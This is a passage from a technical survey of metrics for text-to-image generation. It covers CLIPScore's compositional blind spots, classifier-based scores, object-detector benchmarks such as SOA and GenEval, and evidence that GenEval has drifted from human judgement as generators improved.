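These versions should give worse scores when the captions are shuffled. Detecting the wrong palace is harder, because the text encoder has to give "Bandinelli Palace" and "Korniakt Palace" usefully different embeddings, and the image encoder has to separate the two buildings. The formula also models the relation between text and images with one linear rule for all prompts, which can hardly capture what each named building looks like. The score would probably get worse if a generator replaced hundreds of landmarks with generic buildings, but a single substitution would barely change the average. Some prompts may also have no real photos to compare with, since probably nobody has photographed a peacock in front of Bandinelli Palace.

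Other researchers keep FID and check separately whether the images match the prompt. Qazi, Lall and Mukherjee (2026), in *Text2Thermal*, generate thermal images from text and use FID to compare their results with earlier methods. To check whether the images keep the attributes in the prompt, they compare captions of the generated images with captions of the real ones.

### Training a classifier on the generated pictures

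Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, test whether generated images can replace real ones as training data. They replace every photograph in ImageNet's training set with a generated image of the same class, train a new classifier on these images, and test it on real photographs. The classifier's accuracy is the generator's Classification Accuracy Score. A generator that drew cats for "dog" and dogs for "cat" would score badly, because the classifier would learn the wrong labels.

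The comparison is between BigGAN-deep, a GAN, and VQ-VAE-2, a different type of generator. Accuracy here is the share of real photographs whose correct class was among the classifier's five best guesses.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 91.47% | 331.83 | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 65.92% | 109.39 | 11.78 |
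| VQ-VAE-2 | 77.59% | 43.44 | 38.05 |

Inception Score and FID both favour BigGAN-deep by a wide margin, yet a classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's pictures was much more accurate. Ravuri and Vinyals conclude that neither score predicts this accuracy, which they call the Classification Accuracy Score. They also compressed real photographs with VQ-VAE-2 and reconstructed them, producing near-identical copies. The copies had a worse FID (8.69) than pictures from a less varied setting of BigGAN-deep (7.42), but a classifier trained on the copies reached 89.46 percent accuracy, compared with 62.97 percent for one trained on the BigGAN-deep pictures.

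The method also gives a result for each class, which an overall FID can't do. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's pictures didn't recognise a single real balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener or spatula. But a high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good generator, since one that memorised the training photographs would score as well as the real data.

To extend the idea to buildings, one could generate several hundred pictures for each of many named palaces, train a classifier on them, and test it on real photographs of the same palaces. If the generator drew the same invented façade for every name, the classifier couldn't tell the real buildings apart. This would take far fewer photographs than a separate FID for each palace, because they are needed only for testing. The classifier's accuracy on each building could show that a generator can't draw Bandinelli Palace, but not whether a particular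 picture shows it.

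## What does CLIPScore measure, and which errors does it pass?

Unlike the Inception Score and FID, CLIPScore compares one picture with one text, so it changes when someone shuffles the captions among the pictures. It uses CLIP, whose two neural networks turn pictures and texts into embeddings. Hessel and colleagues report that OpenAI collected CLIP's training pictures and captions by running 500,000 search queries, including common words, two-word phrases and names, and keeping up to 20,000 pictures for each query.

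The training program takes a batch of pictures with their captions and computes the cosine similarity between every picture and every caption, which is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The program then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched ones. After many batches, a photograph of a peacock has a higher similarity with "a peacock on a lawn" than with "a bowl of soup".

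To score a picture against a text, Hessel and colleagues put the words "A photo depicts" in front of the text, compute both embeddings, and apply this formula:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max( cos(c, v), 0 )

Here c is the embedding of the text and v is the embedding of the picture. The formula turns a negative similarity into zero, although Hessel and colleagues never observed one. The similarities they saw mostly ran from 0 to about 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, so a similarity of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75. The multiplication doesn't change which of two pictures scores higher.

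### Grading captions

Hessel and colleagues first tested CLIPScore on its original task, grading captions for existing photographs, using three collections in which people had rated how well a caption fits a photograph. The table shows Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. CIDEr is an older metric that compares a caption's wording with captions people wrote for the same photograph.

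| Collection of human ratings | CIDEr | Best earlier metric | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | 43.9 | 50.1 | 51.2 |
| Flickr8K-CF | 24.6 | 29.5 | 34.4 |
| Composite | 37.7 | 52.4 | 53.8 |

CLIPScore beat every earlier metric on all three. It was also good at catching a single wrong noun. For each of 32,000 photographs, Hessel and colleagues compared the true caption with a copy in which one noun phrase was wrong, such as "bicycle" for a photograph of a motorcycle. CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87.2 percent of the time.

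CLIP might have done well because it had memorised the test photographs. To check this, Hessel and colleagues used 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. For each photograph, three of the researchers picked the more accurate of two machine-written captions. CLIPScore matched the majority's choice for 86 percent of the photographs, while agreement among the three researchers was 93 percent.

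CLIPScore also favours literal descriptions. People found a lively comment more engaging than a plain description of the same photograph 65 percent of the time, but CLIPScore was higher for the plain description 80 percent of the time. This is a weakness when rating how engaging captions are, but it does no harm when checking whether a peacock is in the picture.

These tests all keep the photograph fixed and vary the caption, whereas developers of image generators fix the prompt and compare the pictures. The wrong captions in the noun test each contain a wrong word, but a generator can make mistakes that checking each word would miss. If the prompt is "a brown dog and a black cat" and the picture shows a black dog and a brown cat, every word in the prompt still describes something in the picture.

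### If an embedding were a sum of words

As a simplified model, suppose CLIP's text network gave each important word its own vector and added the vectors together. Addition ignores order, so "a brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat" would both become brown + dog + black + cat, and any picture would get the same CLIPScore with either text.

Suppose also that the picture network adds up the directions of everything visible. Then a picture with the right colours and one with the colours swapped would both have a similarity of 1 with the prompt. A brown dog alone would have a similarity of 2 ÷ (2 × √2), or about 0.71, and a brown dog with a black horse would have 3/4. In this model, leaving out or replacing an object lowers the score, but swapping the colours doesn't.

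If we ignore the small words, the prompt "A peacock in front of Bandinelli Palace" becomes peacock + Bandinelli + palace. The score depends on whether the image encoder recognises individual buildings. If it does, the embedding of a picture of Bandinelli Palace includes the Bandinelli direction, and the embedding of a picture of Korniakt Palace includes a different one. If it doesn't, both buildings add only the palace direction.

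| Picture | Similarity if the network recognises the buildings | Similarity if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Bandinelli Palace, no peacock | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Peacock behind Bandinelli Palace | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Peacock in front of a generic palace | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Peacock in front of Korniakt Palace | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Real CLIP similarities are much lower than these, so only the order within each column matters. Leaving out the peacock lowers the score in both columns, while placing it behind the palace doesn't change either score. The two lookalikes score lower than the correct picture only if the network recognises the buildings, and otherwise they tie with it.

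### How close CLIP comes to this

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether real models behave in this way, using ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. (A "bag of words" is a text reduced to its words without their order.) In one part, the model gets a photograph and two captions, one of which swaps the descriptions of two objects, such as "the crouching cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouching door". CLIP gave the correct caption the higher similarity 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. In another part, the wrong caption reverses a relation, such as "the tree is behind the dog" for a photograph of a dog behind a tree. Putting the peacock behind the palace is an error of this kind. CLIP was right 56 percent of the time on spatial relations, which is close to guessing.

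Two other models, BLIP and X-VLM, reached 88 and 87 percent on the exchanged descriptions, so models of this general type can do the task.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the weakness to the way CLIP is trained. The mismatched captions in a training batch usually describe quite different scenes, so the network can tell a photograph of a horse eating grass from one of a kitchen by matching "horse" and "grass". Training does not reward it for learning which is eating which. To test this, they shuffled the words of every caption and used the shuffled captions to search for the right photograph. Most models did only slightly worse. Cutting the photographs into nine tiles and rearranging them also made little difference.

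*Winoground* is a smaller and stricter test by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022). Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". The text score counts the examples in which a model picks the right caption for each photograph. The image score counts those in which it picks the right photograph for each caption, and the group score counts those in which it does both.

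| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

The image score matters most for evaluating generators because it compares pictures for a fixed text, and CLIP does worse on it than random guessing. In the simplified model, this can happen because word order hardly affects the text embedding. The two captions then have nearly the same embedding, so CLIP picks the same photograph for both, and one of the two choices must be wrong.

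CLIP did much better on 26 examples in which rearranging the words also changes their form or part of speech, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". Its text score on these was 80.77, slightly above the human score of 76.92, so CLIP can use differences in the words themselves.

Some examples in *Winoground* are difficult for other reasons. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5 percent of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5 percent contain unusual text. CLIP would score below chance even without these. It solved 32 examples, for a group score of 8 percent, and if all 32 were among the 272 or so that remain, its score would be about 12 percent.

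### Tests that a blind model can pass

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also points out that programs made many of the wrong captions in ARO and similar benchmarks by swapping or shuffling words. This often produces nonsense such as "the grass is eating the horse", which can be rejected without seeing the image. Hsieh and colleagues gave the captions to two models that never receive the image, one that estimates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar. These models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 existing benchmark tasks.

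CLIP's poor results still count against it, because these tests were easier than they looked. But some reported improvements are now in doubt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained CLIP with shuffled captions as additional wrong answers, and a model can score better after such training just by learning to reject odd sentences. *Winoground* avoids the problem because each caption is right for one of two photographs and wrong for the other. A model that ignores the images would choose the same caption both times and get a text score of zero.

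Hsieh and colleagues built a fairer benchmark, *SugarCrepe*, with 7,512 examples. They had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions and checked by hand that each one was wrong for its photograph. They selected examples so that the two blind models could no longer pick out the true caption from the text alone. Some wrong captions replace a word, some add something, and some swap two elements, such as "group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches" for a photograph of a man swinging a racket while a group watches.

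Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, report CLIP's results on this benchmark. CLIP chose the true caption 80 percent of the time when the wrong one replaced something, 73 percent when it added something, and 62 percent when it swapped two elements. The simplified model predicts roughly this pattern, since only a swap leaves the set of words unchanged. The retrained version of CLIP improved from 48 to 86 percent on ARO's shuffled COCO captions, but gained only 5 to 14 points on these three groups. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from the flaw in ARO, though some of it was real.

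### The information is there, but the angle misses it

Contrary to the simplified model, Koishigarina and colleagues show that CLIP's embeddings do record which colour belongs to which object. They trained a linear classifier on computer-generated scenes of two objects to identify the colour of one of them, such as the cube, from the image embedding alone. It was right 96 percent of the time on combinations of colour and object that were not in its training data, compared with 12 percent for guessing among the eight colours. For text embeddings it was right every time.

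A harder version used pictures full of green spheres and red cubes, with a single red sphere added to half the pictures. The red sphere would barely change a plain sum of features, because the pictures already contain many red objects and many spheres. Yet a linear classifier detected it more than 80 percent of the time, even with 35 objects in the picture.

When CLIP compared pictures with captions for the same kind of two-object scenes, the similarity was higher for the right caption in only 50 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The image and text networks seem to store the pairing of colour and object differently, and training didn't require their representations to match. CLIPScore uses only this comparison, so the information in the separate embeddings doesn't help it.

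### Colours and a narrow range

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis with Attention Map Control of Diffusion Models*, tested CLIPScore on pictures generated from prompts that named two things with different colours, such as "a black cat and a yellow dog". They picked 100 pictures that all their human raters had judged correct, which gave 200 coloured things. For each thing, they wrote the phrase with each of 11 colours ("a black cat", "a red cat" and so on) and checked which phrase had the highest CLIP similarity with the picture.

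CLIP scored the right colour highest for only 43 percent of the 200 objects. Guessing would give 9 percent, so CLIP does respond to colour. Each picture also contained a second object in another colour, and when CLIP got the colour wrong, it may often have picked that one.

Wang and colleagues needed a measure that could separate their image generator from earlier ones, and CLIP similarity hardly did. People judged 43.3 percent of the new generator's pictures of everyday things correct, compared with 35.5 percent for an earlier method, Attend-and-Excite. The average CLIP similarity with the full prompt was 0.343 for the new generator and 0.338 for Attend-and-Excite. The human judgments and CLIP similarities used different sets of prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in CLIP similarity is tiny.

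Part of the reason is that CLIP places all pictures in one region of its embedding space and all texts in another, so the angle between a picture and a text varies little. Kim, Kwon and Uh (2024) found in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* that even opposite attributes could get similar scores. They spread out the values by measuring each picture from the average of all pictures and each text from the average of all texts. This raised the accuracy of classifying labelled features in celebrity photographs from 79.8 to 81.7 percent. The small gain suggests that the narrow range of angles is only a minor part of the problem.

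### Scoring higher than real photographs

Generators can also become specialised in scoring well on a metric that compares pictures with texts, as already happened with an older metric, R-precision. According to Hinz and colleagues, R-precision uses a pair of networks similar to CLIP to embed a generated picture, its own caption and 99 captions drawn at random from the dataset. The score is the percentage of pictures for which the true caption is the closest match.

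In a comparison by Hinz and colleagues, real COCO photographs scored 68.58, while the best generators of the time scored above 88, with DM-GAN at 91.87, even though their pictures were plainly unrealistic. Hinz and colleagues suspect that the generators matched the background to a word in the caption. The generated pictures tended to be very white if the caption mentioned snow, very blue for "surf" and very green for "grass". In a real photograph, a person or an animal often hides much of the background, so the match is weaker.

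They also offer a simpler explanation. The networks that compute R-precision were used to train the generators, which may therefore have learned to produce images that those particular networks score highly. The two explanations are compatible, since a uniformly white image could be an easy way to raise the similarity with "snow".

R-precision is also weak at checking named entities. The 99 random captions will rarely include another palace, so a picture of Korniakt Palace could easily be closest to the prompt about Bandinelli Palace. Drawing the 99 captions from prompts about other palaces would make a much better test, as long as the networks could tell the buildings apart.

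CLIPScore shows the same pattern. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) generated a picture for each of 1,000 COCO captions with each of four models. Three people rated every picture, and the original photograph, from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the caption and how real it looked.

| Source of the pictures | Match with caption (people) | Realism (people) | CLIPScore |
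|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.78 | 4.49 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion | 4.35 | 3.09 | 0.78 |
| LAFITE | 3.73 | 1.77 | 0.82 |
| CogView2 | 3.55 | 2.19 | 0.68 |
| GLIDE | 2.96 | 2.56 | 0.68 |

LAFITE had the highest CLIPScore, although people rated its images the least realistic and a poorer match to the text than Stable Diffusion's. LAFITE is a GAN whose training rewarded high CLIP similarity, so its score partly measured how well that training had worked. Stable Diffusion had no such training, but it still scored slightly above the real photographs, which people rated clearly higher for both realism and match to the text. Otani and colleagues conclude that CLIPScore is saturated, meaning that good generators have already reached the level where it no longer distinguishes between images.

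CLIPScore is somewhat useful in this table because it puts Stable Diffusion well ahead of CogView2 and GLIDE, as people did. But it gives CogView2 and GLIDE the same score, although people saw a clear difference in how well they matched the captions. The Stable Diffusion version in the study dates from 2022, and newer generators are much better, so most comparisons between them now fall in the range where CLIPScore does little to distinguish models.

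### Names in news photographs

Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on captions that can't always be checked just by looking at the image. They used photographs from *New York Times* articles, where 95 percent of the captions contain at least one name. For 106 photographs, they had about 2,100 human judgements of which of two machine-written captions was closer to the newspaper's own. CLIPScore matched 65 percent of these judgements, and guessing would match 50 percent. METEOR, an older metric that compares a caption's words with those of a human-written one, matched 93 percent.

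The set-up favoured METEOR, because the human judges compared each caption with the newspaper's, which METEOR also used and CLIPScore didn't. CLIPScore did well when the evidence was visible in the picture. It scored the year 1933 higher than 1977 for a black-and-white photograph, and it confidently identified Muhammad Ali in a photograph of him boxing.

CLIPScore's most common failures involved captions that no one could check from the photograph. For one picture of a room, CLIPScore was higher for a caption that placed the dining room at Elle Decor. People preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York, because the newspaper's caption explained that the League was touring the home, which the photograph did not show.

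Bandinelli Palace lies between these cases. Unlike with the Junior League's tour, a person could confirm its identity from a reference photograph. But CLIP scores a picture without one, using only what it learned from the captioned images in its training data, which probably include far more photographs of Muhammad Ali than of this townhouse in Lviv. In the table of simplified similarities, Ali belongs in the column for things the network recognises, and Bandinelli Palace may well belong in the other. Finding out how often CLIP fails to recognise such entities would require comparing its scores with human ratings of less famous entities.

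The name may also distort the score. The text network was probably trained on captions about Florence in which "Bandinelli" is the surname of a Renaissance sculptor. If so, an invented Florentine palace might score higher than the real building in Lviv, because it would fit the name's association with Florence.

CLIP's image network also works with little detail. The version Hessel and colleagues used shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide. Generated images are often 1,024 pixels wide, so a window 60 pixels wide shrinks to about 13, less than half the width of a patch. Details that could help a person tell two Renaissance façades apart, such as the shape of a window frame or the pattern of the stonework, may be mostly lost before the network processes the image.

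CLIPScore can also miss the end of a long prompt. CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), including two that mark the start and end of the text. That is enough for about 50 or 60 English words, and software usually cuts off the rest. The prompt "A peacock in front of Bandinelli Palace" fits, but if a hundred words about the bird, the light and the weather came before the palace's name, the name would not affect the score.

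### Newer encoders and scores trained on preferences

Koishigarina and colleagues improved binding without changing CLIP, by multiplying each text embedding by a single matrix before comparing it with the image. They train the matrix on ordinary captions and on copies in which the descriptions are swapped. On the two-object scenes, this raised accuracy from 50–58 percent to 94–97 percent. The gains were smaller on real photographs. With a matrix trained on COCO, accuracy rose from 62 to 74 percent on *SugarCrepe* swaps and from 63 to 82 percent on ARO's relations, but only from 63 to 69 percent on ARO's swapped descriptions.

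The matrix made CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects. It works for colours because both networks already encode them, and it only has to align the two encodings. It can't supply knowledge that CLIP lacks, so it won't help if the text network has learned nothing about what Bandinelli Palace looks like.

SigLIP, a successor to CLIP from Google, is trained to judge separately whether each text matches each picture, whereas CLIP's training compares all the captions in a batch with one another. But the wrong texts are still mostly captions of unrelated pictures, so the argument of Yuksekgonul and colleagues should also apply to SigLIP. Matching the main words is usually enough to pick out the right text, so changing the objective alone does little to teach the network who is in front of whom.

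PickScore, from 2023, is a CLIP model trained further on people's choices of the better of two generated pictures for the same prompt. This training can lead it to penalise distorted hands, and also a missing peacock if voters noticed it. It is much less likely to lead it to penalise a picture of Korniakt Palace when the prompt asked for Bandinelli Palace. Most voters wouldn't know the building, so they would have no reason to vote against a handsome picture of the wrong one, and might even prefer it.

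Like CLIPScore, PickScore reduces the prompt and the picture to one embedding each and compares the two. VQAScore instead uses a model to answer whether the picture shows what the text describes.

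## Can an object detector check whether the objects are there?

CLIPScore gives one number for a whole image and prompt, so it can't show which object is missing. An object detector can help because it lists each object it finds, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

Hinz and colleagues turned this idea into a metric called Semantic Object Accuracy (SOA). Their detector, YOLOv3, recognises the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, from people and dogs to toasters and hair driers. The metric works like this:

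1. For each of the 80 labels, search COCO's captions for words that imply the object. For "dog" the words are "dog" and "pup", and the search skips phrases such as "hot dog" and "corn dog".
2. Generate three pictures for each caption. (The exception is "person", which has over 60,000 captions. Hinz and colleagues picked 30,000 of them at random and generated one picture for each.)
3. Run YOLOv3 on every picture. Record 1 if it finds at least one object with the right label, and 0 otherwise.
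4. Average the results in two ways. SOA-I is the share of all pictures in which the detector found the object. SOA-C is the same share for each label separately, averaged over the 80 labels.

SOA-I and SOA-C can differ widely. Suppose a generator gets 900 captions about dogs and 100 about toasters, and the detector finds a dog in 810 of the dog images and a toaster in 10 of the toaster images. SOA-I is 820 out of 1,000, or 82 percent, while SOA-C is the average of 90 and 10 percent, which is 50 percent, so SOA-C is the better guide to rare objects.

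Searching for words still goes wrong sometimes. The caption "A double parking meter decorated with cat art" counts as a request for a cat.

### Scores and human preferences

Hinz and colleagues also asked 200 people to compare five generators. For each of 5,000 captions, participants saw one picture from each generator and chose the one that depicted the caption best. Each caption appeared twice, for a total of 10,000 choices. OP-GAN is the researchers' own generator.

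| Source of the pictures | Chosen as best | SOA-C | SOA-I | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | not included | 74.97 | 80.84 | 6.09 | 34.88 |
| OP-GAN | 25.17% | 35.85 | 50.47 | 24.70 | 27.88 |
| DM-GAN | 22.42% | 33.44 | 48.03 | 27.34 | 32.32 |
| Obj-GAN | 20.96% | 27.14 | 41.24 | 36.52 | 24.09 |
| AttnGAN | 16.80% | 25.88 | 39.01 | 33.10 | 23.61 |
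| AttnGAN with object pathway | 14.65% | 25.46 | 40.48 | 33.35 | 24.76 |

SOA-C ranks the five generators in the same order as people did. FID matches the human ranking for the top two, but it ranks Obj-GAN last, while people ranked it third. The Inception Score ranks DM-GAN above OP-GAN and puts the generator that people liked least in third place. Five generators are too few to prove much, but SOA-C did at least as well as any other metric in the study.

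Real photographs also scored about twice as high as the best generator, as they should have. The same generators had beaten real photographs on R-precision, but they had trained with the networks used to compute R-precision and not with YOLOv3. The photographs fell well short of 100, probably because the detector misses small or half-hidden objects and because some captions, like the one about cat art, don't call for the object.

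These scores are out of date, since current generators have little trouble drawing a single dog. The difference between common and rare objects is more relevant to named entities, because a particular townhouse in Lviv is presumably much rarer in training data than a toaster. One version of OP-GAN scored 49.7 on the 40 most common labels and 19.3 on the 40 least common, while real photographs scored 78.8 and 71.2.

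### Zebra stripes without a zebra

SOA measures only recall, the share of requested objects that appear. Extra objects don't affect it, so a picture of a dog surrounded by elephants counts as correct for the caption "a dog on a lawn". Hinz and colleagues chose this deliberately because captions rarely list everything in a photograph, and a street with "lots of cars" may well also have people and dogs in it. SOA also ignores number, colour and position. It scores each label separately, so if a caption asks for a person and a pizza, a picture with a pizza but no person still earns credit under "pizza".

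The detector can also be wrong about what it has found. Hinz and colleagues noticed that objects with distinctive surfaces, such as zebras, giraffes and pizzas, had some of the highest scores. Their generators often produced a blob with black and white stripes but no snout or legs, and YOLOv3 labelled it a zebra. An SOA of 80 percent therefore doesn't mean that 80 percent of the objects are recognisable to a person.

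SOA wouldn't test "A peacock in front of Bandinelli Palace" because the prompt contains none of the words SOA searches for. COCO has a label for birds but none for peacocks, palaces or buildings.

### GenEval, step by step

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) extended the method from checking presence to checking binding. Its 553 prompts are templates filled with COCO's object names.

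| Category | Prompts | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a [object] |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a [object] and a [object] |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of [two, three or four] [objects] |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a [colour] [object] |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a [object] [above, below, left of or right of] a [object] |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a [colour] [object] and a [colour] [object] |

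One of the prompts is "a photo of a white toilet and a red apple". The generator draws four pictures for it, and a program checks each of them:

1. A detector called Mask2Former, which learned from COCO photographs, finds the objects and traces their outlines. The program keeps every detection with a confidence above 0.3. If there is no toilet or no apple, the picture fails.
2. For each object, the program crops the picture to its box and paints everything outside the outline grey.
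3. CLIP compares the crop with "a photo of a red apple", "a photo of a pink apple" and so on through the list of colours. The picture passes if the right colour has the highest similarity for both objects.

For counting prompts, the program checks for the right number of boxes. It counts only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.9, because Mask2Former tends to add doubtful extra boxes when several objects of one kind are present. For position prompts, it compares the centres of the two boxes. To count as "left of", for example, one centre must be to the left of the other by a margin that depends on the size of the boxes. A picture scores 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the average of the six category averages.

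CLIP is unreliable about colours when it is given a whole picture of two coloured objects, but cropping and masking remove the second object. Ghosh and colleagues measured the benefit with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On attribute-binding prompts, agreement with people rose from 0.01 for the whole picture to 0.49 with cropping and masking, compared with 0.65 between people.

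To test the whole method, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 pictures. GenEval's result matched the annotators' judgement 83 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for two people judging the same picture. On the 860 pictures that all five annotators judged alike, it matched 91 percent of the time. CLIPScore, with the most favourable pass mark chosen for each category, matched 80 percent of the time overall and 87 percent on those 860 pictures. GenEval's overall lead was small, and CLIPScore was slightly better for single objects and colours. GenEval did better in the harder categories, especially counting, where it was 22 points ahead.

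GenEval also gives a reason for each failure, such as a missing object or a wrong colour, so it can reveal a generator's recurring errors, which a single similarity score can't. Ghosh and colleagues found that IF-XL tended to put the first object named on the left, regardless of the prompt, and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was especially prone to swapping the colours of two objects.

Checking images with an object detector has known weaknesses. If an object has a hole in it, its outline can include background, which can make the colour check wrong. The detector can put overlapping objects of the same kind in one box. A detector trained mainly on photographs does less well on clip art.

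### The 2025 audit

GenEval became a standard benchmark for new image generators. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether GenEval's scores still matched human judgement. They used eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, and made one picture with each generator for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. For the six generators whose training had included longer, rewritten prompts, they made a second set from expanded versions of the prompts, which these systems often use in practice. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt, which gave 23,226 annotations.

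| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
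| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval scores differ from human judgement by about 3 points or less for the two oldest generators, but by 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap between an automatic score and human judgement *benchmark drift*. It matters because papers often claim progress based on gains of 2 or 3 points.

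GenEval also ranks the generators in the wrong order. It puts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 6 points behind Qwen-Image and also behind Bagel, whereas people rated Gemini the best of the eight. GenEval underestimates some generators more than others, so its scores aren't useful for comparing them.

With rewritten prompts, people gave all four of the newest generators scores of at least 94.8. So the prompts are now too easy to distinguish between good generators. This was hard to see because the detector's mistakes kept the automatic scores in the 80s.

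### Why the gap grows

This is partly because the detector has stayed the same while the generated images have changed. Mask2Former was trained on photographs of ordinary hot dogs. *Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it often rejects correct images of a "green hotdog" because it only weakly associates that food with that colour. This mattered less in 2022, when generators frequently failed to draw such unusual combinations. Newer generators draw them well, but the detector often fails to recognise them.

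The rules for counting and position have a similar problem when objects overlap. Ye and colleagues note that objects partly hidden behind others lead to wrong counts. Kamath and colleagues expect GenEval to reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two bounding boxes overlap heavily. These rules work best when objects are clearly separated, so a generator can lose points for arranging them more naturally.

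The gap would grow even if the detector's mistakes never became more common. Suppose it wrongly fails 20 percent of correct pictures and wrongly passes 20 percent of incorrect ones. If people judge a share p of a generator's pictures correct, its GenEval score will be

0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, p is 0.425, so the formula gives 45.5, close to the actual score of 44.8. The generator produces similar numbers of correct and wrong pictures, so the correct pictures that fail and the wrong ones that pass nearly cancel out. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, p is 0.931 and the formula gives 75.9, against an actual score of 75.4. Almost every mistake here is a correct picture failing, because the generator produces very few wrong ones.

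The 20 percent error rate isn't far from the 17 percent disagreement that Ghosh and colleagues found at release. So the audit shows that GenEval's mistakes no longer cancel out, but not that it misjudges a larger share of pictures than it did in 2023. The formula gives 75.4 for Qwen-Image, but the actual score was 81.4, so the detector must score some generators more leniently than others. Adding a fixed correction therefore can't repair the scores.

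The gap may also be older than the audit suggests. In the original study, IF-XL scored 0.72 with human annotators and 0.61 on GenEval, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.57 and 0.50. Annotators in the two studies answered different questions, so the results aren't directly comparable, but GenEval was probably somewhat strict from the beginning.

### More failures that weren't failures

Mun, Cho and Ok found more evidence of this strictness in *EPIC* (2026), which tests a method that repeatedly checks and corrects a picture until it meets the prompt. GenEval failed 227 of their pictures, but GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, accepted 190 of those, or 84 percent.

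| Category | Failed by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 3 | 3 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |

One of them was the picture of the white toilet and red apple, which GenEval had failed because CLIP classed the apple as pink. In other cases, Mask2Former had found no carrot in a picture of a blue carrot, and no toothbrush in a picture of a toothbrush below a pizza.

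GenEval had given this method 90 percent overall, so counting the accepted pictures as correct would raise its score to about 98 percent. That is an upper estimate, because nobody rechecked the pictures GenEval had passed, some of which were presumably wrong, and GPT-5.5 may be too lenient. Mun and colleagues point out that 84 percent isn't the rate at which GenEval fails correct pictures, since they examined only its failures.

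Researchers still use GenEval. *RAISE* (2026), which presents another method for refining pictures, reports an overall score of 0.94 and a perfect score on the two-object task, and describes the benchmark as having "strong human correlation". GenEval's scores matched human judgement much better for the generators of 2023 than they do for those of 2026.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the technical report on an open image generator, takes the opposite view. It compares six recent generators and finds that GPT-Image-2, which people prefer to all the others on a public voting site, ranks only in the middle on GenEval. One configuration of the Boogu team's own generator scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the stronger released version scored 0.85. This is weaker evidence than the audit, because voters also reward beauty and legible lettering, which GenEval doesn't try to measure. The team also warns that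 GenEval's public prompts may have been included in training data.

Several groups have replaced the detector with a judge model. Ye and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the judge in GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval. Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2, in which a judge model answers separate questions about each part of the prompt.

### Detectors that accept any word

Other researchers kept the detector and tried to improve it. An *open-vocabulary detector* has no fixed list of labels and searches a picture for whatever objects it is told to find. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) combines one called YOLO-E with a language model, which extracts the objects from the prompt and adds related words for each, such as "seabird" and "large bird" for "albatross". YOLO-E searches for all of these, and the language model matches each detection to an object in the prompt, so a box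 labelled "bird" can count as the albatross.

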